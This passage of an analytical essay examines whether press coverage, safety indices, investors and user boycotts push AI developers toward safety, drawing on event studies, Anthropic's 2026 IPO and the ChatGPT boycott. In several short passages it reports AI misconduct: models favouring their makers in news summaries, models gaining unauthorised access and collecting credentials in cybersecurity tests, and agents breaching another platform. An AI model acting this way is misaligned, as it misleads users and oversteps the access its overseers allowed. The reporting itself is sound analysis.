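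The index is more useful for distinguishing high-ranked companies from low-ranked ones than for choosing between companies ranked next to each other. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is large compared with the disagreement among reviewers. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute can't assess that spending. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in production.

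The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing companies will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That pressure would be strongest if customers used the grades, but the index's key findings include no example of a buyer choosing or dropping a developer because of the grades. The index's influence is hard to measure because a procurement team could easily use it to shortlist developers without saying so.

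Some developers seem to care about the exercise. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had answered the questionnaire for the first time. Five also answered in 2026, although xAI did not. But filling in a questionnaire is much easier than holding back a product. Four of the five that answered in 2026 are the companies that weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative.

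### When the press investigates

Journalists can find things that developers would prefer not to publish. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In 2024 a user's post went viral because Google's new AI search feature had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Anyone could see that this was wrong, and the press only had to repeat it. But the news site Vox had to investigate to uncover contract clauses that barred departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company. Such clauses matter to buyers because employees may be the only people who know about a failure that customers can't see.

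Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model a market in which developers choose whether to make their products safe, and users choose whether to adopt them. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay to follow a reliable news outlet, or follow a free one that guesses. Over time, players copy whichever strategies have worked well for others.

Suppose all users follow the reliable outlet, which judges a developer correctly with probability *q*. A safe developer then sells to a share *q* of users and an unsafe one to a share 1 − *q*. If each sale is worth *b* and safety adds a cost *c* per potential customer, safety pays only if (2*q* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. With sales worth $100 and safety costing $30, the outlet has to be right more than 65% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, safety pays only if it costs less than $20. In the simulations, safe development also collapses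 when reporting is too inaccurate, or when either reporting or safety costs too much.

The payoffs also give users a reason to free-ride. Once every developer is safe, a user who adopts everything does better than one who pays for news, because there are no unsafe products left to avoid. If enough users stop following the news, unsafe products become profitable again.

News outlets have their own incentives too. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators and "commentators", meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, to the market. When commentators always report accurately on developers, users learn to trust them, developers build safe products and the market does not need formal regulation. When commentators can choose whether to investigate, accurate reporting collapses if they gain little by being right and lose little by being wrong.

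In their model, investigating is worthwhile if

*y* × *w* × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating,

where *y* is the share of users who follow the commentators' advice and *w* is the chance that a verdict without an investigation would be wrong. Suppose half of users follow the advice, a guess is wrong half the time and an investigation costs $50,000. The reward and penalty together then have to exceed $200,000. If a guess is wrong only one time in ten, they have to exceed $1 million. Commentators therefore have least reason to investigate when most developers are careful, so a rare careless one could go unnoticed.

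Balabanova and colleagues make two assumptions that make the press look more effective than it probably is. First, they assume that an investigation always reveals the truth, but no newspaper can test how well a developer protects its model weights. Second, they assume that a commentator who gets it wrong loses standing, which requires readers to discover the mistake. Readers can't do that when nobody outside the company can observe the safety property, so a newspaper's reputation for accuracy has the same weakness as the developer's reputation for safety.

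### Asking a chatbot about its maker

A buyer might ask an AI model to summarise the news about several developers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their own makers' controversies. After registering their hypotheses and methods, they gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. The prompts included questions about whether a story was accurate, how it reflected on the company, and whether it was grounds for a boycott. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on tone, content and completeness.

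Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were towards stories about that company. They adjusted for some models being more positive about everyone and some stories being less damaging than others, because these differences would have made a simple average misleading. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model was as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

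Models from xAI (0.15), DeepSeek (0.08), Anthropic (0.05) and OpenAI (0.04) favoured their makers. The results for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero and not statistically significant. xAI's result equals roughly 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's about 0.14. In one of the most extreme answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. It advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI for its transparency and speed.

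For three of the four companies, the bias is so small that a buyer would probably not notice it in a single conversation, but it could still matter if it nudges very many buyers the same way. Anthropic's models seem to have expressed doubt that a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. But two of these models also sometimes told users that Anthropic had made them and that users should read their answers with that in mind, which no other company's models did.

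Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had trained this behaviour deliberately, caused it by accident or left models to develop it themselves. The newest models from all four companies showed relatively little bias, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test. The researchers supplied the stories, so they did not measure whether chatbots leave out scandals that a buyer has never heard of, which may be a bigger problem. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking models from several companies, though all the models depend on what developers and journalists have made public.

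### Does distrust attach to one developer or to all of them?

Even accurate news about one developer helps its careful rivals only if people can tell them apart. Surveys from 2026 show plenty of distrust but reveal little about which developers people distrust. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good. Trust in businesses' use of AI had also fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more people were using it. These questions concern AI or business in general, so the answers can't show whether the public trusts Anthropic more than xAI. They do show that distrust and use can rise together, so app deletions and market shares are a better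 guide to whether customers punish a particular developer.

Blame for one AI developer's failure may spread to others. In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) argue that people judge a company guilty by association when they both connect it easily with the company that failed, for example because the two are in the same industry, and see the failure as a sign of a wider problem. Wang and Laufer think people are more likely to see a wider problem when the failure involves AI, because people see AI systems as much alike but expect human workers to differ.

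Wang and Laufer give the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. After one of its cars injured a pedestrian, distrust spread to self-driving cars in general. In another of their examples, *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, and other media companies that used AI then came under scrutiny. These cases illustrate how spillover could work, but Wang and Laufer do not measure how much business the other companies lost.

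Journalists sometimes describe AI failures in the same collective way. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) later called this the first in a wave of safety revelations and listed it as part of an industry-wide crisis of trust. This is one journalist's account, not a measure of public opinion, but such coverage gives readers little reason to think better of OpenAI's competitors.

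When one developer's scandal makes customers distrust the others too, developers gain less from being careful, as in Tirole's model of shared reputations. Suppose every scandal makes customers pay all developers 10% less, and the one responsible a further 5% less. If a rival is likely to cause a scandal soon, a developer will probably suffer the 10% loss whatever it does, so its own care mainly protects the other 5%. If customers could tell which developers were careful, they might switch to those developers after a rival's scandal, and care would become more profitable.

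Wang and Laufer advise companies caught up in another company's crisis to stress that the problem is unique to that company and to explain how their own technology differs. This is sensible advice for a careful company, but a careless one can make the same claims. The explanation should be more convincing if the company can point to third-party evidence. Wang and Laufer also recommend external certification, as a way to avoid technical crises.

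### Should developers advertise safety?

Anthropic has tried harder than most developers to make safety part of its brand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said this reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Gioino argues the strategy may backfire, because constant talk of safety implies that AI in general is unsafe. Amodei instead blames public distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

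Gioino compares Anthropic with airlines, which learned long ago to keep safety out of their advertising. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

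Pan Am's experience is weak evidence that advertising safety is a mistake. A bombing on that scale would have frightened passengers whatever the airline had said beforehand, although its earlier promises may have made Pan Am look worse. The wider taboo among airlines against advertising safety is more informative. An airline that breaks it may win passengers from competitors, but it also reminds people that flying can be dangerous, which hurts every airline. The taboo therefore protects them all, and AI companies could have a similar interest in not advertising safety.

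The comparison fits consumers better than businesses. Nervous passengers may prefer not to think about crashes, but an airline buying aircraft will want detailed safety evidence whatever the manufacturer's advertisements show. Similarly, a hospital choosing an AI model has to consider what could go wrong, and a developer that refused to discuss the subject would probably lose the contract.

Airlines can also stay silent about safety without leaving passengers entirely uninformed, because other people check aircraft and a crash is almost impossible to hide. But many AI failures are visible only to the developer. If AI developers were as silent as airlines, buyers would lose some empty slogans, but also test results, incident reports and safety frameworks, which are much of the evidence available to journalists and the index's reviewers.

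## Do investors punish companies for safety failures?

Customers often can't tell which developers are safer, but investors have a strong reason to try. They lose money if a scandal drives customers away, and large funds pay analysts to predict such losses. Share prices also react within minutes, whereas lost sales may take months to show up in a company's accounts.

A fall in the share price after a safety failure is an early estimate of what the failure will cost the company, not an extra punishment on top of the lost sales. If investors expect the company to lose future profits worth $1 billion today, its market value should fall by about $1 billion. Adding the two figures would count the same loss twice.

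### How researchers measure the damage

Shares rise and fall for many reasons, so researchers use event studies to isolate the effect of one piece of news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains the method. Researchers first use past prices to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and the industry. From that relationship they predict the return for the day of the news, then subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

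Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day newspapers report that its product has injured people, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 5%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is −3.8%, a loss of $7.6 billion.

Only part of this loss is reputational. If investors expect the company to pay $2 billion in fines and damages and $600 million for repairs, $5 billion remains. Researchers treat that $5 billion as the reputational loss, meaning the profits the company will miss as customers leave or pay less and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

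The remainder also includes every cost the researcher overlooked. If the company had saved money by skipping tests and now has to run them, its shares will fall even if no customer thinks worse of it. The method can also understate the loss. If investors already thought a scandal was 40% likely, the share price reflected 40% of the damage before the news broke, and the fall afterward reflects only the other 60%.

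Investors' reactions are particularly hard to measure for AI companies, because news about one company often moves the shares of others. Johannesson and colleagues illustrate the problem with Intel, which announced in July 2020 that its next generation of chips would be late. Intel's shares fell and those of its competitor AMD rose, so comparing Intel with an industry index that includes AMD makes Intel's loss look larger than it was.

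A safety failure at one AI developer could easily lower its competitors' share prices too, since distrust can spread to the rest of the industry. Suppose a developer's shares usually move in step with an index of AI companies. After an accident, its shares fall 5%, and worries about the whole industry lower the index by 2%. A researcher who subtracts the index's fall records an abnormal return of −3%, although the accident caused the entire 5% fall. Leaving the affected competitors out of the index would reduce this error, but with so few leading developers, there may be few companies left for comparison.

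### Recalls, crashes and false accounts

Economists have applied event studies to product safety since the 1980s. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) examined drug and car recalls, mostly from the 1970s. It found that shareholders of the recalling companies lost far more than it cost to destroy or repair the faulty products, and that competitors' shareholders lost money too.

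The result for cars did not hold up well when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the data. They found little evidence that recalls significantly reduced carmakers' share prices. Investors may react less to car recalls than to drug recalls because car recalls are common and usually end with a free repair, while a drug recall may make patients doubt whether they should take the medicine at all. An AI developer that fixes an embarrassing fault with a quick update is probably closer to the carmaker.

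Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated airline crashes by who was at fault. When the airline was to blame, for instance because of pilot error, its shares fell about 2%, but when it was not, the fall was not statistically significant. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the 2% loss, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damage to the airline's reputation.

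This is some of the best evidence that reputation can encourage care, because a careful airline gains an advantage when investors punish negligence but not bad luck. But after a crash, early evidence often points to a cause, and official investigators later publish their conclusions. AI incidents rarely get such an investigation, so investors may find it much harder to tell a careless developer from an unlucky one.

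The largest reputational losses come from financial misreporting. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American regulators pursued for it between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the estimated reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all legal and regulatory penalties combined.

They also estimated that for each dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it loses that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth comes out. Legal penalties account for 36 cents of the additional loss and damage to reputation for $2.71. The reputational figure is again a remainder, so it may include other bad news about the business that came out at the same time, but it would have to be far too high for legal penalties to be the bigger deterrent.

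### When the victims are strangers

The result for pollution is very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell more when legal penalties were larger, but the loss in market value roughly equalled the penalties, leaving little to attribute to lost reputation.

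This is probably because the people harmed by pollution are seldom the polluter's customers. If investors expect those customers to stay, the fine is the only reason to sell the shares.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties on British financial companies. It found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had hurt third parties. The regulators announced nothing until an investigation was over, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time. This makes it easier to separate the reputational loss from the fine.

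A disaster that harms strangers can still be very expensive for shareholders if the law makes the company pay. BP lost about half its market value, roughly $100 billion, in the ten weeks after its Macondo well blew out in 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. It later put the cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, mainly for cleanup, compensation and fines. Expected legal and repair costs also explain part of the steep falls in Volkswagen's and Boeing's share prices after their scandals. Such falls are sometimes cited as proof that reputation matters, but they often reflect legal liability instead.

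The pattern suggests that investors in AI developers will react most to errors that hurt paying users and to false statements in financial reports. They will probably react less when criminals use a model to attack someone who has never been a customer, unless lawsuits or new regulations follow. Theft of a model's weights is a mixed case because most of the harm might fall on strangers, but business customers could reasonably wonder whether a company that failed to protect its own most valuable files is protecting theirs.

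### Why studies of data breaches disagree

Listed companies have had few serious AI incidents, so researchers often look to cyberattacks, which are far more common. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 attacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. On average, a company lost $309 million of market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger for severe attacks, for a company's first attack, and for attacks that major outlets such as CNN or the *Financial Times* covered.

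Companies with stronger data-privacy systems also lost more. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that a breach damages trust more when people had believed the company was secure. This fits the idea that a good reputation gives a company more to lose. So a developer that has built its brand on safety could suffer more from a given failure than a competitor of which people expected less.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers the same years but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. It estimates an average abnormal return of −0.89%, which adds up to $277 billion in losses over the period. This result looks highly significant with ordinary statistical methods but is not significant after two corrections.

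One correction accounts for share prices swinging more than usual around an incident. A researcher who compares those swings with a quiet month may mistake noise for a meaningful change. The other correction accounts for similarities among the affected companies, which tend to make their shares move together for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

Even a slight correlation between abnormal returns makes their average much less reliable. Suppose a study covers 100 incidents, and the abnormal returns typically differ from their average by 4 percentage points. If the returns are independent, chance will typically shift the average by about 0.4 points, so a result of −0.89% would be hard to dismiss as luck. A correlation of only 0.05 between each pair of returns raises that typical shift to almost a full point, and −0.89% could then easily be luck.

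The loss may still be real even though it is no longer statistically significant. The best estimate is still −0.89%, and some incidents clearly did hurt companies. Maréchal and colleagues found an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, when data leaked, and 5.2% for companies in the health sector. They found no reliable effect for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. This resembles the contrast between customers and strangers, since a leak exposes customers' information while a ransomware attack may only interrupt the company's own work. But researchers who test many subgroups will find some significant results by chance, so the figure for health companies needs confirmation.

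A few giant companies can also inflate the average loss in dollars, since a 0.1% dip at a company worth $2 trillion is $2 billion. Maréchal and colleagues put the median loss for a US-listed company at $123 million per incident. Based on cyberattacks, we should therefore expect an AI failure to lower a company's market value by around 1%, with wide uncertainty, rather than cause a collapse.

### What breached companies spend to win back trust

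A 1% loss can still change what managers do. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) followed companies for several years after data breaches. They chose breaches because most leave the product unchanged, which makes a fall in value easier to attribute to reputation. A leak of staff records at Coca-Cola, for example, didn't change the drink. The researchers also studied 2,700 other episodes in which negative news raised a company's reputational risk.

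Shares fell by 1–1.5% around both kinds of event. The companies were also worth less relative to the book value of their assets for up to five years. This longer effect is harder to attribute to the breach because many other things happen to a company in five years, although Akey and colleagues compared breached companies with others in the same industry and year.

After a breach, the companies invested more in information technology and were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports. They also gave between $700,000 and $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected companies, and their political committees gave $100,000 to $250,000 more per election cycle. Companies with major government contracts increased their political giving most. Wages rose by $600 to $1,200 per employee, but only after breaches of employees' own records.

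Only some of this spending makes another breach less likely. Better security protects customers, while charitable or political donations improve the company's standing with people whose opinion matters to it. Both may benefit shareholders. Likewise, an AI developer that has suffered a scandal could spend money on safety research, a charitable foundation, or lobbying, and a recovering share price wouldn't show which it chose.

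### Evidence from companies that use AI

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average. Small ones lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by safety, then privacy, then fairness.

The ranking is roughly what we would expect if investors care about what customers notice. A customer quickly notices when a chatbot gives the wrong price, but someone turned down for a loan by a biased algorithm may never find out why, and may not have become a customer anyway. But the 120 events are split among four types, so there are only about 30 of each, and the accuracy failures may simply have been more serious. The companies in the study offer AI services, and many presumably bought the underlying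 model from someone else. As in Tsoy's model, the developer may bear only part of their losses, through lower fees.

Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares how share prices moved after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 across companies with different ESG scores, which are rating agencies' assessments of environmental, social and governance practices. The study excludes technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

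In the two weeks after the release, companies with low scores did about 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores. The effect was stronger for companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security. Options that insure against a crash in low-scoring companies' shares also became more expensive. Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI scandal.

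When investors require a higher return, the share price falls at once. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $125 to an investor who requires 8% a year. If the investor requires 8.2% because of a new risk of scandal, the share is worth about $122, or 2.4% less. The company then gets less money for each new share it sells, even if the scandal never happens.

Investors almost entirely limited their punishment to the worst-rated fifth of companies, which did 2.3 points worse than those in the middle. Differences among better-rated companies were small. Ceccarelli and Wang assume in their model that improving bad management prevents more accidents than improving good management, which would explain this pattern. In the model, if the worst management adds 8 percentage points to the chance of an accident, average management adds 2 and the best adds none. If investors treated AI developers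 the same way, a careless developer would have a reason to become average but little reason to improve further.

The timing warrants caution because, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and share prices jumped. A coincidence is less likely because Ceccarelli and Wang adjusted for industry and other company characteristics, and found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

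A second result is harder to explain as compensation for risk. From January 2023 to December 2024, among companies with high exposure to AI, buying low-rated shares and betting against high-rated ones would have gained around 55%. In the example of the $10 share, a 4% price drop corresponds to a rise of only a third of a percentage point in the required annual return, and an 8% drop corresponds to less than one point. Most of the 55% gain must have come from something else, such as unexpectedly good business at the low-rated companies. Their managers might understandably conclude that investors didn't mind the risks very much.

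The ratings also complicate the case for reputation, because investors in this study told careful companies from careless ones with the help of rating agencies. An ESG score is much less rigorous than an audit, but unlike a brand, it is based on an outside assessment of the company.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far larger loss, with an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04%. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from only five companies, so one company could account for most of it. Four losses of 5% and one of about 85% would give the same average. Companies that had incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those that did not, so they may have been in trouble for other reasons. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days,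 which hardly suggests that investors saw a danger to the whole industry.

### Alphabet's two bad days

The best-known falls in a leading AI developer's share price after AI errors are several years old. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger (2023) reported that Google's parent company lost $100 billion of market value in one day. The fall came after an advertisement showed Bard wrongly saying that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system.

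The chatbot's mistake about astronomy can't alone explain the $100 billion drop in Google's market value. The day before, Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine with OpenAI's technology built in. Investors were already worried that Google was falling behind, and the error seemed to confirm it. Their reaction gave Google reason both to make its chatbot more accurate and to hurry.

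In February 2024, Google's Gemini model generated historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped the model from generating images of people on a Thursday. Its shares hardly moved that day or the next, then fell by more than 4% on the Monday. An event study of only the day of the suspension would have found almost no effect, while one with a longer window might have attributed to Gemini a fall caused by other news over the weekend.

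Alphabet's shares recovered from both falls, and by the end of 2025 they traded at about three times their price after the Bard error. They might have risen even more without the errors, so the recovery doesn't show that the errors were harmless. But a manager looking back would have seen little reason to fear for the company's future.

### What share prices can reveal about the leading developers

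OpenAI has no listed shares, so no event study can measure how investors reacted to its safety failures. Outsiders can watch its partners' shares, but those companies have many other sources of profit. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but they also profit from many other products. If AI products made up a tenth of a company's value and a scandal destroyed a tenth of that, the shares would fall by 1%, which is an ordinary day's movement.

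Anthropic is the exception, because it is listed and sells little except AI. It began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026), the company sold shares at $83 each, and a 17% rise on the first day valued it at about $1.75 trillion.

At that size, even a small percentage loss is a powerful incentive. A scandal that took 2% off Anthropic's value would cost its shareholders $35 billion. A precaution that reduced the yearly chance of such a scandal by one percentage point would be worth about $350 million a year to them, enough to pay for about 350 specialists at $1 million each. Even a mild reaction from investors can therefore make some safety work profitable, provided they find out about failures and expect customers to care.

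But investors can put only limited pressure on Anthropic's managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Shareholders who think the company is reckless, or too cautious, can sell but can't easily replace the managers. A low share price would matter to employees who own shares, and to the company when it needs to raise money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, so Anthropic will probably need investors' goodwill again.

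### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks of investing. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The length of the risk list in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the company fears for its reputation, because companies list every danger they can think of to avoid being sued over an omission. But the same legal threat makes a prospectus more informative than an advertisement. If Anthropic misled investors about safety and they found out, the evidence on false financial accounts suggests that the punishment could be much harsher than for an accident that hurt strangers.

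The prospectus describes reputation as fragile. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a warning that any safety controversy, real or merely perceived, could significantly damage the business, "regardless of fault or frequency". If this is right, AI investors will be less discriminating than airline investors, which would weaken a developer's incentive to be careful.

In another passage quoted by Lansing, Anthropic also says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds to examine it more closely than "less transparent competitors". It still disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that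 the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Anthropic's share price cannot show how investors reacted to news of the incidents. The company began the listing process with a confidential filing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), but trading started only in November, after investors had already allowed for everything in the prospectus when deciding what to pay. The price might have been higher without the incidents, but nobody can observe what it would have been.

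A company's caution can also damage its reputation. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering agencies to stop using the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists this dispute as a possible cause of "significant reputational harm", because customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The same refusal that some people admire makes others worry that Anthropic is an unreliable supplier.

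Anthropic also admits that speed and safety conflict. Mills reports that the company warns in its prospectus that models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures, and that its success depends on having the best models. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later the company delayed its next model on its own, so either the prospectus was a poor guide to its intentions or its intentions changed.

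Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else. This is largely because the law requires a prospectus to protect investors, whose interests only partly overlap with the public's. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders could then lose their entire investment and still bear only a fraction of the harm.

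### How the shares moved on safety news

Safety was in the news on Anthropic's first day of trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. These objections evidently did not deter the buyers who pushed the shares up 17%, although new shares often jump on their first day because companies tend to sell them cheaply.

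The share price then fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*), a drop of at least 14% from the first day's close. In the same week, Mills (2026) reported staff concerns about the most powerful internal models in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. By 4 December, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026).

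| Date in 2026 | Safety news | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Protest at headquarters | Up 17% from $83, to about $97 |
| 24 November | Report of employees' fears | Below $83 at some point in the first week |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | Up about 7% when the market opened |
| 4 December | None in particular | About $120 |

The clearest test came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market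 opened, although investors who cared only about speed should have sold.

Investors may have been responding to expected profits rather than to safety itself. They may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little and reassure business customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that a failure could hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among businesses. If so, paying for precautions early could increase profits.

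The shares may have risen for other reasons. The weekend before, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them might have bought the shares because the technology sounded powerful. Amodei also proposed rules for the whole industry, including independent testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Those rules would slow Anthropic's competitors too. A rise at the opening also may not last until the close.

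An event study can't yet separate these explanations. Researchers normally use several months of prices to estimate how a share moves with the market, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. The market was also unusually turbulent. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value in October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). If Anthropic's shares typically moved by 5% a day for reasons unrelated to safety, a rise or fall of 7% or more would occur on about one day in six.

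The rise counts against the fear that investors would punish any listed developer that slowed down for safety, since at least one short delay did not cause an immediate collapse. We can infer much less from it about a delay of a year, or one that allowed a competitor to take the lead.

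## Do users leave after AI incidents, and do developers then change?

Usage figures show how customers react to a scandal more directly than investors' estimates do. The clearest case so far began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology because the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network under a contract worth up to $200 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store that weekend.

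### The boycott in numbers

The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often on Saturday 28 February than the day before. The usual daily change was 9%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days.

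A day-on-day percentage change in uninstalls doesn't show how many people normally delete the app. Suppose an app has 100 million users and 100,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise means that 395,000 delete it, so the app loses an extra 0.3% of its users. If deletions then stayed at three times the normal level for three weeks, the app would lose about another 4%, less anyone who came back. That loss would be noticeable, but far smaller than a reader might expect from "295%". Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using the website.

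Comparing one day with the next also confuses the boycott's effect with the usual weekend drop in use. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were down only 2% from the previous week. Website visits were down 17% from the previous week, but Lee gives the comparison date as 23 February, a Monday, so some of that fall may also be the usual weekend drop.

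The two companies' percentages aren't comparable either, because ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by about 60%. A boycott can greatly expand a small rival's business while barely hurting the company it targets. This affects incentives, because Anthropic probably gained much more from looking principled, relative to its size, than OpenAI lost from looking unprincipled.

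Some of the gain went to Google, which had taken no part in the dispute. US downloads of its Gemini app rose 9%, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%.

### How OpenAI changed the contract

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) set out the original terms on 28 February. The Pentagon could use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI reacted two days later by publishing new language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban explicitly covers tracking people with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement.

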